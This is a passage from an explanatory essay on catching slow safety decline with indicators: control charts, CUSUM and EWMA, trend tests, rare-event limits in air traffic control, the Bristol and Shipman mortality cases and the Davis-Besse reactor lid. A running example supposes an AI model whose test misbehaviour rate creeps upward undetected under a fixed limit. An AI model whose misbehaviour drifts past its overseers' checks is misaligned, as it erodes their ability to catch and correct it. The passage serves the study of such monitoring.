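The formula also assumes that the drift rate stays the same after the indicator crosses the limit. If departures increase the workload and the heavier workload causes more staff to leave, the decline will speed up and the real warning time will be shorter than calculated. Response times can also lengthen, because rebuilding a team that has lost ten experienced inspectors over several years is harder than replacing two.

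A board can't work out its warning time from colours, because they show neither how fast the indicator is drifting nor the level at which harm begins. To know whether the threshold will catch the drift in time, somebody has to follow the trend and know that level, which a scheme that uses only control limits may never have established.

Setting the warning time to zero and solving for the limit gives the latest point at which a signal is still useful:

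latest useful signal = harm level − drift rate × response time

In the last row of the table, this is 2.2% − 0.05% × 6 = 1.9%, which is inside the green band. A developer in that position has to either react to the trend while the reading is still green or lower its limit.

In a comment beneath Flaig's article, Prevette goes further, arguing that an adverse trend should be red even when the current level complies with the requirement, so that people can act before it stops complying. That is right for the developer whose latest useful signal is 1.9%, but it seems too strong as a general rule. A board should respond differently to a small, harmless rise and an intolerable level, but it couldn't tell them apart by colour if both were red. A separate mark could show the trend, leaving the colour to show the current level.

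### Why do very rare events defeat both approaches?

These calculations all assume that there are failures to count, but a very safe system may have almost none. According to Brooker's *Are There Good Air Traffic Management Safety Indicators For Very Safe Systems?* (2006), European air traffic control is so safe that it is very difficult to estimate the underlying rate of mid-air collisions or detect any change in it. The underlying rate is the risk that the system produces, as opposed to the number of collisions that happen to occur.

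*Air Traffic Management Safety Challenges* (Brooker, 2007) reports that commercial jets had 89 fatal accidents over about a decade, only two of which were mid-air collisions. It also cites an ICAO design target that allows 1.5 fatal aircraft accidents from mid-air collisions per 100 million flying hours, for aircraft en route in controlled airspace. A collision that kills people in both aircraft counts as two accidents, so the target allows one such collision in about 133 million flying hours.

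Suppose a region has 10 million of these flying hours a year and exactly meets the target. It would average about one collision every 13 years, or one every seven years if the risk doubled. The chance of a decade with no collision is 47% at the target rate and 22% at the doubled rate, so ten years without a collision are weak evidence that the risk has not changed.

A threshold on the number of collisions can't give early warning here. The lowest possible threshold is one collision, so every year is green until one happens. Because the limit and the harm level are the same event, the first term of the warning-time formula is zero, and the warning time is minus the response time.

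Trend tests do no better. To detect a doubling at least 80% of the time, with false alarms no more than 5% of the time, the region's analysts would need a period long enough to produce about ten collisions at the original rate, which is 133 years. Less rare events pose the same difficulty. A site's accidents might double from three in one period to six in the next, but even if its underlying accident rate were unchanged, at least six of the nine accidents would fall in the second period about a quarter of the time.

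The usual solution, as in the UK's national aviation safety plan, is to measure events earlier in the chain. NATS, which runs air traffic control in the UK, began with airproxes, situations in which a pilot or controller thought that an aircraft's safety was or might have been compromised. NATS's *Future ATM safety measurement* (2013) recounts that airproxes also became less common as safety improved, so the company looked for more frequent events that would give it a more useful sample. An organisation that keeps getting safer may have to replace its indicator repeatedly, and each replacement interrupts the record it would need to spot a slow decline.

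More frequent events also tend to be further from the accident. The collision rate is the rate of incidents multiplied by the share of incidents that end in a collision. If that share doubles while the number of incidents stays the same, the risk of collision doubles but the incident count stays green. This could happen if the last defences weakened, such as the on-board system that tells pilots how to avoid another aircraft.

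Brooker (2006) therefore looks for an indicator close to the end of the chain. The most promising candidate is the number of incidents that air traffic control did not resolve, where all the ground defences had been used up and only later ones remained. A rise in this number would reveal weaker control on the ground, but not a fault in the on-board system. Brooker also considers scoring the severity of each incident and finds the concept promising, but nobody had shown that the existing scoring system could yield estimates of risk.

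In parts of the system where the possible errors are few and regular, analysts can calculate the risk without waiting for collisions. Brooker's 2007 paper describes the method. Analysts measure how often an aircraft strays across another's flight path through a gross navigational error, then multiply by the probability that it passes very close to an aircraft there. Such studies supported reducing the vertical distance between aircraft above 29,000 feet from 2,000 feet to 1,000. The method is much less precise where safety depends on how controllers and pilots deal with an unfolding situation, and analysts can then at best make a rough estimate from how well each layer of defence has worked in the past.

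All such substitutes are hard to check. Brooker asks how anyone could test an estimate of the underlying accident rate when there are too few accidents to compare it with. If the estimate closely follows the count of unresolved incidents, it is not clear why it would be better than the count. If it doesn't, no independent evidence shows which of the two is right. An organisation can therefore have an indicator with plenty of data and a clear trend without knowing whether the risk is following the same trend.

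Kvaløy and Aven (2005), in *An alternative approach to trend analysis in accident data*, see serious problems in using traditional statistical theory for practical safety management. They want analysts to focus on observable quantities, such as next year's number of accidents, and express their uncertainty about those instead of about a hypothetical probability distribution. This makes the uncertainty easier to understand, but it doesn't add any data. For the invented region, the forecast would be a 93% chance of no collision next year if the risk is unchanged, and 86% if it has doubled.

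## Which methods detect slow drift sooner?

Methods that combine many readings detect slow drift sooner than a threshold applied to each reading alone. The invented AI test with 1,000 episodes a month is a good example on which to try them. Its true misbehaviour rate starts at 1.0% and rises by 0.05 percentage points a month, and the amber limit is 2.0%. The developer has a roughly even chance of getting an amber reading by month 11.

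### Shewhart charts and run rules

Walter Shewhart, a physicist at Bell Telephone Laboratories, devised the control chart in the 1920s for factory production. An analyst takes readings from a period when the process was stable, calculates their mean μ and standard deviation σ, and draws control limits at

μ ± 3σ

Only a reading outside the limits warrants a search for its cause. If the readings are independent and follow a normal distribution, an unchanged process gives a false alarm about once in 370 readings. *Shewhart's Forgotten Lessons* (2001) applied the approach to six medical cases, including deaths after children's heart surgery in Bristol.

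In the 1,000-episode test, the upper limit is 19.4 failures, so the chart signals at 20. The amber limit is already 20, so this developer gains nothing from the chart. Only the developer with 10,000 episodes benefits, as the earlier example of a control limit at 130 showed.

Analysts can make the chart more sensitive by adding *run rules*, which count consecutive readings on one side of the mean. A common rule signals after eight in a row. If nothing has changed and each reading is equally likely to fall on either side, the chance that eight particular readings all fall on the same side is 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 0.8%. ICAO's older rule also counts consecutive readings, signalling after two in a row above one line or three in a row above a lower one.

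Each extra rule adds false alarms. Adding the rule of eight to a Shewhart chart cuts the average interval between false alarms from 370 readings to about 150. For this reason, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, advises against relying on such rules for routine monitoring.

Used alone in the invented test, the rule of eight doesn't reach a 50% chance of having signalled until month 15, which is later than the amber limit. The expected readings are above 10 from the first month, so the rule would signal in month 8 if every reading matched its expected value. But real readings vary, and a single reading of 10 or less restarts the count. Slightly more than half of all readings in month 1 would be that low. The rule's false alarms would be very rare, though, so it could be added to another rule with little increase in false alarms.

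### Adding up small excesses

Run rules ignore how far each reading is from the mean. Two other charts use that information.

S. W. Roberts proposed the exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, in 1959. After each reading x, the analyst updates a running average z:

new z = λ × x + (1 − λ) × old z

The average starts at the baseline mean μ. The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly old readings lose influence. If λ is 0.2, the latest reading has a weight of 20%, the one before it 16%, and the one before that 12.8%. The chart signals when z rises above

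μ + L × σ × √(λ / (2 − λ))

where L sets the width of the limit. For the first few readings the exact limit is slightly narrower. The textbook chapter uses λ = 0.2 and L = 2.938, which puts the limit for the 1,000-episode test at 13.1 failures.

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total of excess failures. The analyst picks a reference value a little above the baseline, subtracts it from each reading and adds the result to the total. If the total falls below zero, the analyst resets it to zero. With a reference value of 12 and a limit of 10, the rule for the invented test is

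S = max(0, S + reading − 12)

and it signals when S exceeds 10. The reset matters because a long run of good months would otherwise build up a credit that a later decline would have to use up before anyone noticed it.

The reference value determines what size of change the chart detects fastest. *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lecture slides (Bourazas, 2026), recommends setting it halfway between the baseline and the level to be detected, so a reference value of 12 suits a rise from 10 failures to 14. With this setting, no other chart with the same false-alarm rate detects that change sooner on average. The analyst then chooses the limit based on how many false alarms are acceptable. The manual for the statistics software SAS also describes an economic approach to choosing the reference value and the limit.

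The table applies both charts to the expected readings, without any random variation. Before month 5 the CUSUM stays at zero.

| Month | Expected failures | Failures minus 12 | CUSUM total (limit 10) | EWMA (limit 13.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.8 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 11.2 |
| 6 | 13.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 11.5 |
| 7 | 13.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 11.9 |
| 8 | 14.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 12.3 |
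| 9 | 14.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 12.8 |
| 10 | 15.0 | 3.0 | **10.5** | **13.2** |

Both charts signal in month 10, when the true rate is 1.5%. The expected readings don't reach the amber limit until month 20.

That ten-month advantage is mostly illusory, because random variation usually produces an amber reading well before month 20. The next table gives the binomial probability that each rule has signalled at least once.

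| By the end of month | CUSUM has signalled | A reading has been amber |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5% | 5% |
| 6 | 18% | 11% |
| 8 | 43% | 23% |
| 10 | 71% | 39% |

The CUSUM is more likely than not to have signalled by month 9, and the amber limit by month 12. Random variation brings the typical first amber signal forward by eight months but the typical CUSUM signal by only one, which narrows the CUSUM's lead to about three months. If the true rate stayed at 1.0%, the CUSUM would give false alarms only slightly more often, about once in 20 years compared with about once in 25 for the amber limit.

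A CUSUM signal also gives the developer more information than a single amber. An amber in month 12 would probably be followed by a green, as the earlier calculation for month 11 showed. When the CUSUM signals in month 10 of the noise-free series, it has been above zero for six months, and the average reading over those months is 12 + 10.5/6 = 13.75 failures. This gives the developer an estimate of the new failure rate, about 1.4%, and a rough date for when the deterioration began, though here the date is four months too late.

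A CUSUM adds much less for the developer with 10,000 episodes. With a reference value of 105 and a limit of 50, which are common settings when expressed in standard deviations, the CUSUM signals in month 6 on expected readings. The plain control limit at 130 signals in the same month. The rate rises by half a standard deviation a month in this larger test, compared with a sixth of one in the smaller test, so single readings soon reveal the drift. The developer mainly needs a control limit of some kind.

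### How many years does a small change take to find?

Statisticians compare monitoring rules by their *average run length*, the mean number of readings until a signal. For a Shewhart chart with independent readings, the average run length is 1 divided by the chance that a single reading falls outside the limits. If the true mean rises by one standard deviation, that chance is 2.3%, so the average run length is about 44.

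The textbook chapter gives the following figures for sudden, lasting shifts. The years in brackets assume one reading a quarter.

| Shift in the mean | Shewhart chart | CUSUM | EWMA (λ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 370 (93 years) | 465 (116 years) | 465 (116 years) |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 155 (39 years) | 38 (9.5 years) | 40 (10 years) |
| 1 standard deviation | 44 (11 years) | 10.4 (2.6 years) | 10.4 (2.6 years) |
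| 2 standard deviations | 6.3 (1.6 years) | 4.0 (1 year) | 3.7 (11 months) |
| 3 standard deviations | 2.0 (6 months) | 2.6 (8 months) | 2.4 (7 months) |

For a shift of one standard deviation, the CUSUM and EWMA charts are about four times as fast as the Shewhart chart and give fewer false alarms. With quarterly readings, the Shewhart chart would take 11 years on average to signal, compared with 2.6 years for the faster charts. Even 2.6 years is long, and 9.5 years for the smaller shift is too slow for early warning, but no chart can make up for readings that contain little information.

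A Shewhart chart detects a large shift sooner than a CUSUM does, so many analysts run both. An EWMA with a larger λ is another compromise. At λ = 0.4, it takes an average of 12.7 readings to detect a shift of one standard deviation and just under two to detect a shift of three, with false alarms as frequent as on the Shewhart chart.

These figures assume that the mean jumps to a new level and stays there. In a gradual decline, the mean passes through the smallest shifts first, which are the hardest to detect, so the delay depends on the speed of the drift. *Statistical Process Control* (Knoth, 2024), the manual for a free software package, documents functions that calculate average run lengths for a drifting mean. An organisation can use them to work out how long its own chart would take, on average, to detect the slowest decline it cares about.

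When an organisation thinks it has fixed a problem, it can also restart the CUSUM total at half the limit instead of at zero. According to the textbook chapter, this reduces the average time to detect a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 readings to 6.35, while the average time to a false alarm falls only from 465 readings to 430. This would help the developer in the earlier example check whether adjusting the filter had worked.

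### Testing for a trend

All the charts so far need a baseline. A trend test looks for steady movement within the series itself, so it works without one.

In a *regression test*, the analyst fits a straight line through the readings by least squares. The slope b is the estimated change per period:

b = Σ(t − mean t)(x − mean x) / Σ(t − mean t)²

Here t is the month and x is the reading. The analyst then divides b by its standard error, σ / √Σ(t − mean t)², which measures how far the estimate typically differs from the true slope by chance. A ratio above 2 is fairly good evidence of a trend. In the 1,000-episode test, the expected slope is 0.5 failures a month, and the ratio first passes 2 in month 14. With 10,000 episodes, it passes 2 in month 7.

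The regression is slow to detect the trend in the smaller test because it has to estimate both the starting level and the slope from the same few readings. The CUSUM treated the starting level of 10 as known. If the developer knows the starting level, estimating it anyway delays detection by several months.

A *rank test* uses only the order of the readings, so it doesn't require a straight line or a normal distribution. The usual one, the Mann-Kendall test, compares every pair of readings, adding 1 if the later one is higher and subtracting 1 if it is lower. The total should be near zero if there is no trend. The eight quarterly runway incursion rates given at the beginning form 28 pairs, and the later reading is higher in all of them, so the total is the maximum, 28. If the order were random, the chance of this would be 1 in 40,320.

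A rank test would have given the regulator a fairly strong signal after five of the eight quarters, when the rate was 3.5 and the board was receiving its fifth green report. Five readings have a 1 in 120 chance of being in strictly rising order at random. The test would have signaled one quarter earlier than ICAO's highest alert line. However, few real indicators rise every quarter.

Repeating the test after every new reading raises the chance of a false alarm above the significance level. Poloniecki, Sismanidis and colleagues (2004), in *Retrospective cohort study of false alarm rates*, measured this effect for a related test. They used data on all 371 heart transplants at St George's Hospital in London between 1986 and 2000, when the hospital suspended the programme over its death rate. The test compared mortality with a 15% benchmark and had a 5% chance of a false alarm if used once. When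 they applied it after every operation, the chance of at least one false alarm over the series rose to 17%, and it would approach 100% if testing continued indefinitely.

Trend tests are therefore better for occasional reviews than for continuous monitoring. Analysts could run one on a long record at each annual review and use a CUSUM to detect change between reviews.

### Would these methods have caught Bristol and Shipman?

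Two British medical scandals led statisticians to ask how much earlier such methods could have signalled a problem. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary, too many babies died after heart surgery in the 1980s and 1990s. Harold Shipman, a family doctor near Manchester, murdered patients over more than two decades until police arrested him in 1998.

*Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) analysed past records of three groups: Shipman's patients aged 65 and over from 1979 to 1997, children under one who had heart surgery at Bristol from 1984 to 1995, and adults operated on by a team of heart surgeons in London.

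A *sequential probability ratio test* is a close relative of the CUSUM. It weighs the evidence for two hypotheses, for example that a doctor's patients die at the expected rate or at double that rate. If the doctor has E expected deaths in a year and O actual ones, and deaths follow a Poisson distribution, the year's score is

score = O × ln 2 − E

The analyst adds up the scores and raises an alarm when the total reaches an upper boundary. This boundary is approximately ln((1 − β) / α), where α is the false-alarm probability and β the missed-detection probability that the analyst will accept. *Severe head injury in children*, a study of children's intensive care, used a boundary of 4.6 when both probabilities were 1% and 2.9 when both were 5%.

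A test designed to detect a doubling in deaths can be very slow to detect a 50% increase. Suppose a doctor is expected to have 10 deaths a year but has 20. The total score rises by 3.9 a year and crosses the boundary of 4.6 in the second year. With 15 deaths a year, the total rises by 0.4 a year and would not cross the boundary until the twelfth year.

Risk adjustment prevents a doctor from looking dangerous just because the patients are old or ill. *Debate*, a comparison of methods for monitoring surgeons, gives the scores for individual patients in a test for doubled odds of death. A death adds 0.66 to the total if the patient's expected risk was 3%, but only 0.51 if it was 20%. A survival subtracts 0.03 at 3% risk and 0.18 at 20%.

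With boundaries that Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues considered reasonable, the test could have raised an alarm about Bristol once the 1991 national register of heart surgery had appeared. For Shipman, the alarm could have come in 1985 or in 1997, depending on the data source and whom they compared him with. The London surgeons did not deviate significantly from expected performance.

A signal at the earlier date would have come before most of the murders. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) puts that possible signal at the end of 1985. A woman whom Shipman killed in January 1986 was the 65th of the 215 victims that the public inquiry confirmed, so about 150 died after that point. The twelve-year gap between the two dates shows how much the timing of the signal depended on the comparison group. Spiegelhalter and Best call the detection theoretical because nobody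 had data on death rates by family doctor at the time.

Hindsight also makes the method look better than it is, because the investigators knew which doctor to examine before they chose a test. Poloniecki and colleagues argue that no one can calculate a false-alarm rate when the decision to test and the choice of test come after the bad results.

A fairer test would monitor many doctors at once, most of them innocent. Aylin, Best, Bottle and Marshall ran one for the Shipman inquiry, using deaths from 1993 to 1999 among the patients of 1,009 family doctors (*Following Shipman*, 2003). They designed the CUSUM to detect 97% of doctors whose death rates were raised by two standard deviations, with a 5% false-alarm rate. Shipman was among the 33 doctors who crossed its alarm threshold.

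Spiegelhalter and Best show the charts of 12 doctors who crossed one alarm threshold. Investigators found that the 11 besides Shipman had many deaths in care homes, which probably explained their high rates. A witness statement to the later Thirlwall Inquiry estimates that the signal for Shipman would have come about 18 months before anyone raised concerns about him. This is more modest than the claim of 13 years before his arrest, and probably closer to what a working system could have achieved with those data.

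England and Wales had about 27,000 family doctors. If they had crossed the two thresholds as often as the doctors in the pilot, about 320 would have needed an investigation at one threshold and about 880 at the other. A doctor who killed fewer patients would also have been much harder to find. *Routine mortality monitoring for detecting mass murder in UK general practice* simulated 75 practices with 405,000 patients over three years. The CUSUM was the most sensitive chart, but even with ten excess deaths a year it could only reliably detect more than half of the cases, with a false alarm rate above 15%.

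The method can also be used for routine checks on hospitals. *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* applied a sequential test to 23,020 heart bypass operations in Massachusetts. It set the test to detect a doubling of the odds of death, with a 5% probability of a false alarm and a 10% probability of a missed detection. Over 83 hospital-years, the test raised six alerts at three hospitals, while the state's public reports identified five cases at two hospitals. The similar counts are encouraging, but there are too few cases to establish how reliable the test is.

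### What can go wrong with the charts?

False alarms increase with the number of charts, and a health care regulator can have far more charts than Fluor Hanford's 3,000. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) discusses monitoring more than 200,000 health care indicators at once. If each had a 1 in 370 chance of a false alarm, a single round of readings would produce about 540 false alarms.

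Widening the limits delays detection severely. A Shewhart chart with limits at four standard deviations instead of three gives a false alarm only about once in 16,000 readings, but takes 740 readings on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation. The pilot study of family doctors instead estimated the *false discovery rate*, the share of all alarms that are wrong. An organisation can then choose its threshold by deciding how many wasted investigations it will accept for each real problem.

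Combining several indicators can also reveal a shared decline that none of them shows alone. If twenty independent indicators each worsen by half a standard deviation, a Shewhart chart on any one of them takes 155 readings on average to signal. A chart on their standardised total takes four to five readings, because the worsening adds up while much of the noise cancels out. This only works if the indicators move in the same direction, since improvements in some offset declines in others.

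The standard limits assume that each reading's random error is unrelated to the previous one. Seasons, staff rotas or a backlog of reports can make a high reading likely to follow another high one. Analysts often estimate σ from the differences between neighbouring readings, which shrink when successive readings are similar. With a correlation of 0.5 between successive readings, the estimate is about 30% too low, so limits that should give a false alarm once in 370 readings give one in about 29.

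Cumulative charts also count each high reading as new evidence, even when one temporary cause produced the whole run. At the same correlation, a standard CUSUM gives false alarms more than ten times as often as it should, even with the correct σ. The analyst can model the dependence and chart the residuals, or widen the limits, but needs a long record to do either well.

An organisation usually has to estimate the baseline mean and standard deviation from past readings. If it underestimates the standard deviation, its limits will be too narrow, causing more false alarms. The textbook chapter describes a correction that widens the limits so that, with 90% probability, false alarms are no more frequent than intended. In its example, which uses 100 past readings, the correction raises the EWMA limit's multiplier from 2.938 to 3.384. An organisation that takes monthly readings would need more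 than eight years to collect that many.

If the baseline comes from a period when the indicator was already getting worse, it includes part of the decline, and the chart signals later. Suppose the AI developer with 1,000 episodes had no earlier data and used the first five months of the decline as its baseline. The baseline average would be 11.5 failures instead of 10. With the same allowance of 2 above the baseline, the CUSUM on expected readings would signal in month 13 instead of month 10.

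A moving baseline can hide a slow decline indefinitely. Suppose the developer compares each reading with the average of the previous twelve months, and the rate rises at half the original speed. The expected reading then stays about 1.6 failures above the baseline. This is less than the allowance of 2, so the total never begins to grow, however high the rate climbs. ICAO's yearly recalculation of alert lines has a similar weakness.

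At St George's Hospital, mortality in the heart transplant programme was about 33% over the first four years (14 deaths in 42 operations) and lower for most of the following decade. Poloniecki and colleagues applied a chart that took its baseline from the hospital's own results, and the only change it detected was an improvement. Three of the other methods, which used an outside benchmark of 15% mortality, still showed too many deaths at the end of the series.

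Their CUSUM also shows why the settings need checking. They state that it would take 29 operations on average to detect a rise in mortality from 15% to 20%, and 3,662 to give a false alarm. The false-alarm figure roughly fits the settings on their chart, but the detection figure does not. At 20% mortality, the total grows by an average of 0.025 per operation and has to reach 9.4, which takes about 270 operations. The hospital performed 371 transplants in 14 years, so the delay would have been about ten years rather than one.

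A signal can reflect a real but harmless change. The 11 family doctors with many patients in care homes did have unusually high death rates, but probably for an innocent reason. Spiegelhalter and Best recommend responding to a signal with a cautious investigation in several stages, beginning with the quality of the data and the mix of patients.

An organisation therefore still needs a tolerance limit as well as a control chart. Prevette's proposal, posted under Flaig's article, combines the two by colouring adverse trends red, stable indicators at an unacceptable level yellow, and indicators that are improving or stable at an acceptable level green. This would have turned the runway incursion indicator red well before it reached 5.0. But it would also show green for an AI model whose misbehaviour rate was falling from 4% to 3%, though both rates exceed the developer's 2.0% limit.

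## What happened where such schemes were used?

The Reactor Oversight Process began in April 2000 and gave the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio only green ratings until March 2002, when workers found that acid had eaten a hole through the reactor's steel lid. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a review by the US Congress's audit office, calls this the most serious safety issue in the country's nuclear power industry since the 1979 Three Mile Island accident.

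The leak rate at Davis-Besse more than doubled while staying in the green band, so this was to some extent a case of slow decline within a threshold. But the leak rate was a poor measure of the part that was failing, and the better evidence was scattered across maintenance logs, photographs and inspection reports that nobody read together.

### A hole in the reactor's lid

Davis-Besse is a pressurised water reactor. Its fuel sits in a steel vessel of hot water at almost 150 times atmospheric pressure. The water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. The vessel's lid is more than six inches thick. Sixty-nine metal tubes called nozzles pass through it, most of them for the machinery that moves the control rods.

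The alloy used for the nozzles can crack with age. Water that escapes through a crack usually flashes to steam and leaves dry boric acid crystals, which do little harm. If the acid stays wet, it can corrode carbon steel at up to four inches a year. In 1993, the NRC and the industry judged serious damage from such corrosion unlikely because they expected someone to notice the leak first.

The *Confirmatory Action Letter Response* (2002) from the plant's operator, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company (FENOC), estimated that a crack started around 1990, give or take three years, and that coolant was leaking onto the lid by some time between 1994 and 1996. The corrosion then went on for years.

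In spring 2001, inspectors at another plant found large cracks running around several nozzles, which could have made a nozzle break off. The NRC asked the operators of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for its next refuelling shutdown, and it and the NRC agreed on 16 February 2002.

Workers discovered the damage partly by luck. A cracked nozzle tipped sideways while they were repairing it, and when they looked to see why, they found a cavity about the size of a pineapple next to it. According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, the cavity went through the full thickness of the lid down to a thin stainless steel lining, which was not designed to hold the pressure. The lining had bulged slightly and begun to crack. The NRC later estimated that the reactor could have run for another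 two to thirteen months before the lid failed. The plant stayed shut for two years, which cost FirstEnergy about $640 million.

### What the leak rate showed

Operators calculate a reactor's leakage from a water balance because they cannot check for every leak while it is running. They measure how much coolant the system has lost over a few hours and subtract the leaks they can account for. The remainder is *unidentified leakage*, and Davis-Besse's licence allowed up to one gallon per minute of it. The licence allowed no leakage through the walls of the pressurised system itself, including the nozzles. If the operator found any, it had to shut the reactor down.

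The table combines the figures from GAO and FENOC.

| Period | Unidentified leakage, gallons per minute | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 to mid-1998 | about 0.06 or less | 6% or less |
| April 1999 (peak) | about 0.8 | 80% |
| After repairs in May 1999, until February 2002 | 0.15 to 0.25 | 15% to 25% |

Most of the 1999 peak in unidentified leakage came from the pressure relief valves, not the lid. The valves leaked a little, and this leakage had previously drained into a tank, where staff could measure it. In October 1998, engineers altered the pipes behind the valves because of a concern that later proved unfounded. The leakage then escaped into the air of the containment building and was counted as unidentified.

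FirstEnergy reversed the change in May 1999, and the leak rate dropped sharply. NRC inspectors concluded that the company's efforts to reduce leakage had been effective. The rate was lower than in April, but it was still three to five times its average for 1995 to 1998. Because the relief valves had made April's rate so high, the unexplained leakage that remained looked like an improvement.

The rise was large enough for a simple control chart to detect. According to FENOC, the daily calculations varied by 0.05 to 0.1 gallons per minute, so staff relied on monthly averages. If the standard deviation of a daily figure is 0.1 and the errors are independent, then

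standard deviation of a 30-day average = 0.1 / √30 ≈ 0.018

A rise from 0.06 to 0.15 is about five of these standard deviations. Real leaks also come and go, so sensible limits would have been somewhat wider. Even so, a chart with a baseline from 1995 to 1998 would probably have signalled within a month or two of the repair and kept signalling until the plant shut down.

According to the NRC task force, the official indicator would have turned white only when unidentified leakage reached 0.5 gallons per minute, half the licence limit. The 1999 peak in leakage would have turned it white, but the scheme did not yet exist. By the time the scheme started, the rate was back below 0.3 gallons per minute, and the indicator stayed green throughout.

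A white rating in 1999 would have brought extra NRC inspectors to review how the operator had dealt with the root cause. They might have found the leaking nozzle, but they might equally have checked the relief valves, found a convincing explanation for most of the leakage and stopped looking.

### A leak too small for the indicator

The leak that caused the damage was probably a small part of the total leakage. One calculation for FENOC put the flow through the longest crack at 0.025 gallons per minute, which is 2.5% of the licence limit and 5% of the level at which the indicator would have turned white.

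Other estimates were higher. The boric acid on the lid implied a leak of at least 0.04 gallons per minute. After subtracting the plant's normal leakage, the investigators concluded that the nozzles together had never leaked more than about 0.2 gallons per minute. A more elaborate model that allowed for stresses from the weld gave 0.8 or more, but the plant's leakage measurements contradict that.

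Even the upper end of the plausible range was well inside the green band. A lower threshold would have helped from 1999 but not earlier, when the nozzles were probably already leaking but the plant's total was still 0.06 or less. A CUSUM might have detected a lasting rise of 0.025 within a year if no other leak in the plant had changed, but in a working reactor other leaks change all the time. The company's investigators called coolant leakage "at best a late-term indicator" of leaking nozzles, because the corrosion could be far advanced before it showed up in the leak rate.

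Inspecting the lid was a far more sensitive way to detect a leak. The investigators estimated that a leak of only 0.00001 gallons per minute would leave ten cubic inches of boric acid over one fuel cycle, which is about two years at Davis-Besse. Anyone could see that much on a clean lid. The method only works if someone cleans the lid, inspects all of it and investigates where any new deposit came from.

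The NRC knew about this weakness and in 1993 recommended that the industry consider equipment that could detect leaks far smaller than one gallon per minute. It didn't require this, and by 2002 no US operator of a pressurised water reactor had installed such a system for the nozzles. France and Sweden installed better leak monitoring, but the NRC told GAO that even those systems could not detect the small leaks typical of cracked nozzles. If so, the only real remedy was to inspect the lid more often.

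### The evidence that nobody put together

The plant's staff found boric acid on the lid during the refuelling shutdowns of 1996, 1998 and 2000. They blamed leaking joints above the lid, which had a long history of trouble. But they had found no leaking joints in 1996 and only minor leaks in 1998, while the deposits kept growing. In 2000 the deposits were red-brown, a sign of corroding steel, and workers estimated that 15 gallons had come out through the openings around the lid. Some of the staff had taken a course that covered the meaning of that colour and tested them on it.

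Workers did not finish cleaning the lid in 2000 either. The schedule called for putting the lid back, and someone removed the cleaning equipment after one day without consulting the engineer in charge. The plant's quality auditors then praised the "aggressive cleaning" based on a written report, without looking at the lid or the videotapes of it.

Boric acid also travelled through the air of the containment building and settled on its coolers. Their cleaning record probably shows the clearest trend in the case. Before 1998 the coolers seldom needed cleaning. Between November 1998 and May 2001, workers cleaned them 28 times, including 11 times after the relief valves had stopped leaking into the building.

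A chart of cooler cleanings could also have been misleading. Workers cleaned the coolers less often towards the end of each fuel cycle because the coolant then contains less boric acid. Nobody cleaned them at all from May 2001 until the shutdown, so a simple count would have dropped to zero, even though workers removed fifteen five-gallon buckets of boric acid from the coolers after the shutdown.

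The filters on the radiation monitors clogged too. Staff had changed them monthly, but from late 1998 they changed them weekly and sometimes daily. In May 1999 the filters began to collect a reddish-brown dust. A laboratory identified it as iron oxide and thought it had probably come from a very small steam leak because it was so fine.

These monitors were part of the equipment for detecting coolant leaks. FirstEnergy responded by making them clog less often. It moved the sampling points, put portable air filters in the building, bypassed a cartridge that kept fouling and obtained a licence change so that the reactor could keep running with fewer monitors in service. The NRC task force thought the new sampling points had probably made the monitors worse at detecting leaks.

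According to the task force, someone had to combine three facts to work out that the nozzles were leaking: leakage had continued for years without a known source, steel was corroding somewhere in the building, and the usual explanation for the boric acid on the lid did not hold up. The NRC's resident inspectors, who work at the plant full time, knew most or all of this by spring 2000.

Less information about the leakage reached each higher level of the NRC. Five consecutive inspection reports discussed the leakage in 1999, but the list of issues that managers used to assess the plant included only two entries from them, both praising the operator. When the new oversight process began in 2000, inspectors could report only issues of more than minor significance. Leakage below the limit did not qualify, so it disappeared from the reports.

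In 2001 an NRC team examined how well the plant dealt with its problems. It chose cases by reading one-line summaries of the plant's internal reports. The summary for the lid mentioned boric acid leaking from the openings but left out its colour, its quantity and the photographs, and the team did not select that report. The plant produced thousands of such reports a year, too many to read in full, but the summary hid detail in much the same way as a colour on a dashboard.

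The NRC regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer, so it spent little time on the plant in meetings. Its regional office was also short of staff and busy with plants that had worse ratings.

### How much was the green band to blame?

Part of the failure occurred because the leakage rose but stayed below the limit. Staff at the NRC's regional office said they had not considered the leakage serious, partly because it was below the limit and partly because the operator always had a plausible explanation. Neither the licence nor the NRC's guidance covered a rate that rose well above normal while staying below one gallon per minute. A rule based on the plant's own earlier readings would have required someone to keep explaining the leakage after the repair of May 1999, when the relief valves could no longer be blamed and an inspection of the joints had found no leaks.

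The leak rate gave no useful warning in the mid-1990s, when corrosion was probably starting, because it was a poor indicator of the problem. No threshold or chart would have made it useful then.

The leak went undetected for so long mainly because the NRC and the operator failed to combine the evidence they had. By April 2000 they had enough information to find it almost two years before they did, without any new indicator. The NRC task force gave three main reasons why nobody prevented the damage: the NRC failed to combine what it knew, the plant neglected safety problems, and the NRC, the plant and the industry failed to learn from earlier leaks.

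Hindsight makes the connections look easier to spot than they were, as it did with Shipman. The task force already knew the lid was damaged when it went through the logs, whereas an inspector in 2000 had to pick the relevant reports out of thousands, most of which described harmless faults. Still, the NRC had discussed this type of damage in 1993, and rust in the air of a building full of boric acid is an unusual finding.

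A formal way of combining indicators might have helped. If the plant had charted the leak rate, filter changes and cooler cleanings together, the chart would have shown all three rising within a few months of each other in late 1998. The relief valves would have explained much of that rise, but they could not explain why all three stayed above their old levels after May 1999.

### What the auditors asked for and what the NRC changed

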